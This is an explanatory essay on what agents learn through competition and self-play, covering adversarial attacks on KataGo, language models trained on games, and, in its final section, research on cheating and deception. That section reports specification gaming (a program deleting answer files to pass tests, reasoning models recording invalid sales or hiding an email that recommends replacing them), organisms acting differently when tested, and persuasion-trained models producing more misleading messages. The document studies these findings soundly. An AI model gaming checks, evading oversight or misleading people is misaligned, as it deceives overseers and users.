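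Suppose an adversary can steer 90% of its games into this position and loses all the others. It wins 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of its games, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.71, even though the same mistake barely shows up in self-play.

Two copies of a policy can appear to be in equilibrium because neither gains from small changes to its usual play, even though a very different policy would beat both. Gleave and colleagues call this a local equilibrium, and note that an adversary starting from random play is likely to begin outside the region that leads back to it. The convergence proofs for fictitious self-play avoid this problem by assuming a full best response, which would find the winning attack wherever it was. Real training learns only from the games the policies happen to play, so it can miss that attack.

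The explanation is plausible for Go, since ring-shaped groups are rare in normal games, but it may be incomplete. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe that failed on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but they cannot rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

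### Training against the attack

Adding the missing positions to KataGo's training stopped the original adversary but not a retrained version of it. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary eventually won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still used a ring attack, in a slightly different form.

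Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, the vision transformer and a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. For each defence, the researchers then looked for an attack that still worked.

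| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or transformer's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
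| Nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a dead enemy group comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. More search helps more against the gift attack than against rings.

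The arms race gives the best evidence for adversarial training. Its final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so faster ways to find attacks could make the process more effective.

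The rarity of rings in self-play seems to explain how the gap arose better than why it persists. New attacks still took much less compute than training the final program. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much, and the adversary from the final round used 26%. The differences between ring attacks also look minor to people, who can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them. The program apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general danger.

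Gleave and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the runner. After more training against the adversarial blocker, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first one had. The training still helped somewhat, since the new blocker had to trip the runner physically instead of just confusing it. But it also made the runner worse against the normal blocker. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play competently against the normal blocker, and one trained against both lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, compared with 48% before.

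### Would more varied opponents be enough?

Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as PSRO might find ring attacks automatically and learn to counter them. Ding tested how exploitable the policies from such methods are by freezing each one and training a PPO agent to beat it. A policy pre-trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all those from two-player methods, and Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can improve robustness. But the PPO agent eventually won more than half its games against every policy, so none had reached an equilibrium.

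Pim Niemeijer had time to look for a reliable way to beat Ataraxos at Stratego and didn't find one, which is somewhat encouraging. However, Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their trained adversaries did. Failure by human players to find a weakness is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than failure by an opponent trained to find one.

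Variety is harder to arrange when agents have to cooperate. If an adversary earns reward whenever its partner does badly, it can ruin the task for both, which teaches the partner very little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents this self-sabotage and produces policies that cope better with unfamiliar partners. Another approach varies the situation instead of the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a trained policy fails, without training an adversary. Finding faults this way takes less work, but someone still has to correct them in a way that generalises.

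Changing the network architecture may also help. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in a Go program, and reports that this cut an existing ring adversary's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the published version, adds that the mean squared error in recognising ring patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07. These are substantial improvements, but resisting an existing adversary is easier than resisting one trained against the new network. KataGo's earlier defence resisted an existing adversary but failed against one trained to beat the defended version.

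KataGo has changed since these attacks. Its training page lists stronger networks released in March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that a later move to transformers has reduced misreadings of complicated fights. Neither page reports a test against a newly trained adversary. The ratings on KataGo's page come from games between KataGo networks, which could all share a blind spot. It is therefore unclear whether the current program is robust, and the record of earlier versions gives little reason to assume that it is.

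### The attack is also an emergent skill

The ring attack is an emergent skill because the adversary's reward had no term for rings, nobody demonstrated the attack, and it worked repeatedly. It is also an exploit because it depends on a flaw in the opponent. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the patched KataGo, so the adversary had evidently learned something fairly sophisticated.

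The adversary's skill also transferred poorly to other opponents. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But the Go expert who had studied the adversary's games beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have used ring attacks against several more programs. The weakness was therefore more widespread than the adversary's results suggested. The people who copied the attack understood the idea well enough to adapt it to other opponents, whereas the adversary had learned to create a ring against KataGo's particular patterns of play.

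## What do language models learn by competing with one another?

The skills described so far were mostly limited to tasks similar to the contests that produced them. Researchers who train language models on games hope for broader gains, such as improvement at mathematics from playing poker and noughts and crosses. Test scores do rise after this kind of training. It is harder to say what the models have learned from the games, because they had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including worked mathematics and advice on poker.

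### One model in both seats

A language model plays a game through text. The prompt describes the rules and the current position, and the model replies with some reasoning followed by a move in a fixed format. An ordinary program, the game engine, reads the move, updates the position and describes it to the other player. At the end, the engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw, without ever scoring the reasoning. In self-play, one model plays both sides, and the prompt states which side it is playing.

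This creates a difficulty that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAMESMITH*. The two returns always sum to zero, so the model's average return over both seats is zero however well or badly it plays, and there is nothing to maximise. The training procedure therefore treats one seat as the learner and the other seat's moves as a fixed part of the environment, then does the same with the seats swapped and adds the two updates together. Each seat contributes

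(R − b) × ∇log π(replies from that seat)

Here R is the seat's result, and ∇log π is the change to the network that would make its replies more likely. The baseline b is that seat's expected result, and it does the same job as the value function in hide-and-seek.

Figures from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) show why each seat needs its own baseline. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of self-play games and the second 37.6%. The first player's expected return was therefore 0.624 − 0.376 = 0.248, and the second's was −0.248.

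| Result | R − b with no baseline | R − b with a baseline for each seat |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.752 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.248 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1.248 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.752 |

With separate baselines, a win from the worse seat counts for more. A single shared baseline would not help, because it would average zero. Separate baselines make the update less noisy without changing its direction on average. In this example the mean square of R − b falls only from 1 to 0.94, but it would fall to 0.36 if the first player won 90% of games.

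Liu and colleagues kept a running average for each game and seat as a baseline. When they removed these baselines, the model's reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. It isn't obvious why the effect was so large, since the two seats were winning almost equally often in the run with baselines at step 128, around when the other run collapsed. Perhaps some games favored one seat and some favored the other.

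### Noughts and crosses, poker and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained language models on three games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, which rewards bluffing, each player receives one of three cards and bets on having the higher one. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that each values differently. Training took 400 steps, or about a day on eight graphics processors. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in training.

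For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Model | Mean score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

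Self-play did better than imitation for every model, and the first result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds. But only base models, which have learned to continue text and have had little or no training in answering questions, made large gains. The last two models, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

A base model has much to learn before strategy matters. At the start of training, the average self-play game lasted 1.69 moves, although nobody can win noughts and crosses in fewer than five. The model was presumably making illegal moves or replying in the wrong format. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, a player that moved at random did better than the base model at noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker.

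The base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini at Pig, a dice game that none of the models trained on. After self-play on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6%. It is very unlikely to have learned about probability this way, since noughts and crosses involves no chance. An instruction-tuned model that had never trained on the games also won 97.6% at Pig. Over six games, that model averaged 57.6%, compared with 59.5% for the base model after self-play on all three training games. Competition apparently taught the base model much of what ordinary instruction training would have.

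Some evidence suggests that self-play also teaches a more specific skill. On larger versions of the training games (a 5 × 5 board, five cards or eight resources), the self-play model won 36.1% of games on average, against 18.4% for the imitator and 11.0% for the base model. The imitator had also learned the format, so format alone is unlikely to explain its lower score.

### Did the opponent have to improve?

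Liu and colleagues used Kuhn poker to test training against a skilled but fixed opponent, which Hill's experiment with attackers and defenders, described earlier, did not include. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.0 on the eight tests before training. It scored 29.6 after training against a fixed Mistral model, 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 43.4 after self-play on the same game. Training against a random opponent made its performance collapse.

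The model trained against Gemini did get better at beating it, winning none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent. But ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, so the reasoning tests are better evidence that something went wrong.

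This supports the idea that an improving opponent helps, but Gemini was too strong at first, and a model learns little from one-sided games. Part of the problem may therefore have been the gap in strength rather than Gemini's failure to improve. Training against a fixed opponent of about the model's own strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Habits that may carry over

To find out what the model had learned from the games, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns of reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. It found three that appeared in both the games and the solutions late in training.

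| Pattern | Share of poker games | Share of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising regularities | 35% | 45% |

They describe this as transfer from games to mathematics, and the model's mathematics scores rose over the same period. But similar frequencies in two subjects do not show that one caused the other, and working through cases is a standard method in mathematics textbooks. A model trained for just as long on something other than games might show the same pattern.

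They did run a comparison of this kind for test scores. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 it reached by training on games. Training on mathematics and then on games raised it to 48.1. Three simple games did nearly as well as practice on mathematics itself, which is impressive. But Kuhn poker alone accounted for most of the gain, and a game with three cards seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics. More likely, both kinds of practice encouraged the model to reason at length and finish with a clear answer.

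### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that a reward for winning cannot distinguish broadly useful habits from narrow ones. A model can win at poker because it has learned that a king usually beats a queen, or because it has listed the possible cases and compared their expected values. Both methods receive a reward of +1, but only the second helps in mathematics. They add that the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas each step in a mathematics problem can change what remains to be solved.

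Their remedy replaces the usual R − b, which they call A, with

A × φ + 0.2ψ

GPT-4 assigns both scores from the model's reasoning. φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game.

φ multiplies both the reward for a win and the penalty for a loss. It is near 0 when a model relies on a habit specific to the game, so the model learns little from that game whether it wins or loses. A model that reasons abstractly and loses gets the full penalty. φ therefore concentrates learning on games with abstract reasoning, without directly rewarding abstraction. ψ directly rewards coherent reasoning, so coherent reasoning is not an emergent skill in this system, although any improvement in mathematics might be.

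Feng and colleagues used the same three games and reran SPIRAL with its official code. Their version of SPIRAL scored well below the original.

| Test | Base model | SPIRAL, rerun | Stratagem | SPIRAL, original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
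| Mean of the eight tests in SPIRAL | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

Stratagem clearly beat the rerun but not the scores Liu and colleagues reported. The two groups tested their models somewhat differently, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. Some differences are also small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a rise from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. The diagnosis is plausible, but these results are weak evidence that Stratagem improves on self-play when self-play works well.

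### Would more games help?

Another response is to train on more games, so that habits specific to one game are less useful. *MARSHAL* (2025) extended this kind of self-play to several games. According to Li and colleagues, *MARSHAL* and *SPIRAL* both identified the supply of new games as their main constraint.

Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 invent games. It wrote the rules inside one of three templates, whose fixed code assigns rewards and keeps hidden cards hidden. In one new game, a stone trapped between two enemy stones is captured. In another, the cards in each hand are added up and the total is divided by a fixed number, and the hand with the larger remainder wins. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game for which the two versions produced different results.

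This check matters because models trained by self-play will exploit a faulty game as readily as a sound one. To test their checks, the researchers planted 30 faults in the original three games. The checks caught all of them. Swapping the winner and the loser would have trained a model to lose, and only the comparison with a second version revealed that fault.

GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 were admitted. Together with the three SPIRAL games, they made 29 families with 336 verified variants. Of these variants, 163 change the rules or the size of the game. The other 173 change only the text, such as the symbols on the board, so the total of 336 somewhat overstates the variety.

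Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, a process called distillation. The smaller model then trained by self-play. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. They also trained copies of the smaller model to imitate Qwen3-32B on other material of equal length. The non-game material consisted of logic, spatial and mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly.

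| Model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: three SPIRAL games | Imitation: GameSmith games | GameSmith imitation, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating a larger model on games raised the mean score by 17.0 points and self-play then added 2.4, so imitation accounted for about seven-eighths of the improvement. Most of the gain from imitation did not depend on games, since imitating the same model on non-game problems raised the mean by 15.3 points. For Mistral-Nemo, training on non-game problems raised the mean by 5.8 points more than training on games.

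The split probably understates what self-play could do by itself, because self-play came after imitation, which had already made the easiest gains. In SPIRAL, self-play started directly from the same base model and added 10.5 points, on a different set of tests. However, the self-play scores come from a selected checkpoint and the imitation scores from the end of training, which may slightly inflate self-play's share.

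When Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from the training data and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's score fell to 28.8 because the model learned to answer without reasoning. This shows how training on moves alone can damage a model, but not how much the moves would teach a model that kept reasoning.

Training on a wider variety of games improved imitation, which scored 59.1 with 4 game families and 63.5 with 23 when the number of recorded games was held constant. Adding recorded games beyond about 1,000 made little difference. Variety also kept self-play competitive. As Qwen3-4B-Base improved, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25% on the three SPIRAL games but stayed low on the new ones.

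However, with so many variants the model meets each one only a few times, so a separate running average for every variant and seat is unreliable. With baselines of that kind, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues instead blended two estimates:

b = (nȳ + 4m)/(n + 4)

Here ȳ is the average result of n other games with the same rules, size and seat in the current batch, and m is a prediction from results across all the games. When n = 4, the two count equally, so if ȳ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. They also subtracted a simple estimate of how good each position was. This version produced the gain of 2.4 points.

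Self-play made little difference to how well the model played. On variants it had not trained on, it won 39.7% of short matches against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain on the reasoning tests is therefore hard to attribute to much better strategy.

A useful further control would be to give the non-game model a second stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the known answers to the non-game problems. This would show whether the last 2.4 points required an opponent.

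### Setting problems and writing players

Two copies of a model can also compete without playing a game, if one sets problems for the other. The software system described earlier did this with bugs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, did it with questions that require a search engine. An examiner searches for facts and builds a question from them, and a student tries to answer it. If the student succeeds in k of n attempts, the examiner's reward for difficulty is

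(n − k)/(n − 1) when 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

If the student makes five attempts at a problem, the examiner's reward is 1 when one attempt succeeds, 0.25 when four succeed, and 0 when all or none succeed. As with the bugs, the reward is highest for a problem that the student can only just solve.

No person writes any of the questions. The examiner builds each one by searching, and the search also leaves a record of how it did so. A third copy of the model, the teacher, sees this record and guides the student's answer word by word. The student never sees the record, so it still has to learn to find the answer.

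On seven tests, Qwen3-8B answered an average of 21.3% of questions correctly before training and 40.0% afterwards. A system trained on labelled questions reached 34.7%, and an earlier self-play system without the teacher reached 39.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on questions the model sets itself. The teacher mainly speeds up learning, by a factor of two to three according to Zhang and colleagues. The model also learns from facts that the search engine supplies.

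In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a language model write programs that compete, rather than compete itself. A program might, for example, control a car chasing another car. The model then writes new programs based on how earlier ones performed. They argue that ordinary self-play often gets stuck at a local optimum and fails to find varied solutions. A language model can avoid this by using its knowledge to propose a completely different approach.

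The researchers compare three versions of their method. One keeps improving the programs through competition, one looks for new kinds of program regardless of how well they perform, and one collects programs that are both varied and good. They consider the third the most promising. They also tested the method in a contest where an attacker tries to get past a language model's defences.

In this method, the skill is in a program that people can read, so it is easier to see what a strategy does than it would be from a network's weights. But reading the program does not establish where the strategy came from. A program may be new to the contest and still use a method that appeared many times in the published code the model was trained on.

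### New skills or old ones drawn out?

For all the systems in this section, it is uncertain whether the model learned a skill by competing or already had it. AlphaZero began with random play, so any opening it knew must have come from its own games. A language model may have had a skill before it began competing and seldom used it. Training would then be useful for drawing the skill out, but the model would not have discovered it by competing.

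Researchers usually test this by giving the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will usually look incapable on a single attempt, but it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80%, it has become far more reliable at something it could already do. If the original model never succeeds however often it tries, training has more likely taught it a new skill.

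*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to models trained on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up when allowed many. The paper concludes that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the originals. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. However, longer training appeared to improve reasoning modestly.

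There are exceptions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a model never solved, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved completely after reinforcement learning in stages. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that training can combine skills in ways the original model does not find by repeated sampling, provided the model already has the component skills.

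*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests how to reconcile these results. In its experiments, reinforcement learning added real ability only when the original training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Self-play meets the second condition well because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Mathematics tests are unlikely to meet the first because the original training covers mathematics thoroughly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects can improve mathematics scores, and interpreted this as a sign that the model mostly had the ability already. Larger models may behave differently. In the same work, a 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage on a mathematics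 competition as the number of attempts grew, but a 32-billion-parameter model did not.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from October, still describes the question as debated, and tests the competing explanations by intervening directly on the original model. But for the game-trained models, the evidence favours the view that competition mostly drew out existing skills. Base models gained far more than models with further training, a three-card game did nearly as well as three games, and mathematics practice produced a similar gain. Imitation may be a better source of new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that learning from a stronger teacher expands the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. But skills learned this way, like the copied software repairs described earlier, are not emergent.

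The main results for SPIRAL, Stratagem and GameSmith all measure success on a single attempt, so they cannot settle the question. A better test would compare each model before and after self-play over hundreds of attempts at each problem. The original model should get examples of the required format, so that it does not fail only because of formatting. The problems should also be hard to guess, because random guessing on a four-option question succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

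GameSmith's invented games would suit such a test better than mathematics, because the models are less likely to have been trained on text about them. Researchers could start from positions that a player can win only by finding several correct moves in a row against perfect play. If the original model never found the winning sequence in thousands of attempts, and the self-play model found it regularly even though no teacher had shown it the game, that would be good evidence of a new skill.

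## Does competition teach agents to cheat or deceive?

An agent rewarded for winning gets the same reward whether it outplays its opponent, tricks the opponent into a mistake or crashes the opponent's software. Competition could therefore teach agents behaviour that people would call cheating or lying. These behaviours raise different problems. When an agent exploits a flaw in the game, as the box-surfing seekers did, the designers can often fix it. Bluffing at poker misleads an opponent, but the rules allow it and the opponent expects it. An agent that makes false claims to customers or voters misleads people who have not agreed to any such rules.

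### Winning by breaking the game

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate students at the University of Texas at Austin held a noughts-and-crosses tournament on an unlimited board, where five marks in a row won. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square enormously far away. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. The network did not need to represent its opponents' memory to play this way, because evolution selected networks for winning and this move won games.

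Exploits are harder to identify when there is no intended way to play. In 1990 Tom Ray created Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Some of them lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead, which made them shorter and so quicker to copy. Others evolved immunity to these parasites, and some captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves. The parasites relied on a feature Ray had built in, which let programs find pieces of code by matching patterns, so it is debatable whether this was an exploit or just good play.

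Most of the exploits in the collection did not need a rival. When Karl Sims scored his block creatures on their average speed, they grew tall and fell over. In an experiment on repairing faulty software, an evolved program deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the test then gave it a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot be used to tell whether exploits are more common in contests. But a contest does offer extra opportunities for them, because in a zero-sum game an agent gains as much from damaging its rival's play as from improving its own, and the rival's software may also have flaws.

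Language models also exploit flaws in their tasks. In a 2025 chess experiment, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may exploit the set-up when they face a stronger chess engine. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) consider this a single toy setting, and built eight more varied ones for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it sorts a user's email and can hide a message that recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. Every leading model they tested exploited flaws at least some of the time in most of the settings.

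The study also compared four pairs of open models, in which one model had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. That model exploited flaws more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because some of the models without the extra training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature, or allowing it to give up, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. The extra training rewarded checkable answers to mathematics and programming problems, among other things, so models can apparently learn to exploit flaws without competing against anyone.

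### Why a poker player has to bluff

Bluffing is different, because it only makes sense against an opponent. The simplest demonstration is Kuhn poker, one of the games researchers have used to train language models. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* works out every optimal way to play it.

Each player puts one coin in the pot and receives one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player one either passes or bets another coin. If player one passes, player two can either bet or pass too. If both pass, the higher card wins. A player who faces a bet must either call by matching it or fold and lose the first coin.

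Suppose player one always opens with a pass, which is one of the optimal ways to play. Player two should always bet with a 3, since player one may call with a 2. Player two should never bet with a 2, because player one will fold a 1 and call with a 3. Player two must still choose b, the fraction of hands with a 1 on which to bluff by betting.

Now suppose that player one holds a 2 and player two bets. Player two must have a 3, which always bets, or a 1, which bets a fraction b of the time. The probability of a bluff is therefore b/(1 + b). Calling gains two coins against a bluff and loses two against a 3, while folding always loses one. The two choices are equally good when

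2(b − 1)/(1 + b) = −1

which gives b = 1/3. If player two bluffs less than this, player one should always fold a 2, and if player two bluffs more, player one should always call with it. Adding up the six possible deals, player two gains an average of b/6 coins per hand if player one folds and (1 − 2b)/6 if player one calls. Player one will choose whichever is smaller.

| How often player two bets with a 1 | Player one's best reply with a 2 | Player two's average gain per hand |
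|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| One time in six | Fold | 0.028 coins |
| One time in three | Either | 0.056 coins |
| Half the time | Call | 0 |
| Always | Call | −0.167 coins |

Player two therefore does best by bluffing a third of the time. Never bluffing hurts player two even more if player one sometimes bets first. By Kuhn's table of payoffs, a player two who never bluffs loses 1/18 of a coin per hand to the best opponent, instead of winning 1/18.

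Against an optimal opponent, bluffing with a 1 loses player two one coin on average, the same as passing. The profit comes from betting with a 3, the best card, because an opponent who knows that some bets are bluffs will sometimes call.

This calculation involves only coins and probabilities. A program rewarded only for its winnings has to bluff to play this position optimally, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive. Bluffing also doesn't fool a good opponent in the ordinary sense, because player one, holding a 2, can know that a quarter of the bets are bluffs without knowing which ones.

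How much a player bluffs also depends on the stakes and on whether the player goes first or second. Player one can play the original game optimally without ever bluffing. If the bet is twice the size of the first coin, neither player needs to bluff, so a program that bluffs in the original game but not in this version has not become more honest.

### Bluffs and false signals in larger games

Self-play programs appear to bluff in Stratego, although nobody can calculate the optimal amount of bluffing in that game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives examples from DeepNash's games. In one, DeepNash used a hidden Scout, a weak piece, to chase an 8 as if the Scout were a 10, the strongest piece. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash played a hidden 10 as if it were a weaker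 piece. The opponent was fooled, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

The examples show that the moves misled the opponents, but not how often DeepNash made such moves. A Scout might also chase an 8 for some other reason. Better evidence would be a count of how often DeepNash used strong and weak pieces the same way in similar positions.

Sokota and colleagues write that Barrage Stratego, a version with 8 pieces a side instead of 40, calls for more bluffing than the full game. Their program Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked human players. This suggests that it hides its pieces well, although we can't tell from match results how much it won by bluffing and how much by its other strengths.

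The survey *AI Deception* (2023) gives two further cases. The poker program Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards, and the other players folded. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area where it would not attack. But AlphaStar began by imitating human players, who also feint, so feinting may not be an emergent skill.

An experiment with robots shows more clearly what competition contributes. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small wheeled robots that scored by finding food and avoiding poison. The food and poison were both red lights that looked the same from a distance, and each robot had a blue light that others could see. Lehman and colleagues report that under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was, for example by lighting up when they reached it. But when some robots had come to treat blue as a sign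 of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison.

In other competitive experiments, the researchers expected the robots to leave their lights off, but some lit up at the food and drove behind it, where others could not see them. Across these experiments, similar robots evolved honest signals when their interests were aligned and misleading ones when they were rivals. This supports the view that competition can produce deceptive behaviour rather than only reveal it, though the account gives no figures for how often each kind of signal evolved.

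### Misleading people outside the game

Selection can also mislead researchers. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are programs that outcompete each other by copying themselves faster. He wanted to stop them from getting faster, so he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself more quickly than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

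Ofria then varied the test's inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the normal environment. The organisms had no representation of Ofria or his purpose. They evolved this behaviour because he removed only those that copied faster during the test.

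Language models can mislead people more directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then trained on the message the majority preferred. In one version, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

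El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals and used GPT-4o to check every message for misleading claims. These results are for the version with comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
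| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased for both models. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The largest was from about 17 messages in 1,024 to 49, which El and Zou report as a rise of 188.6%. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance.

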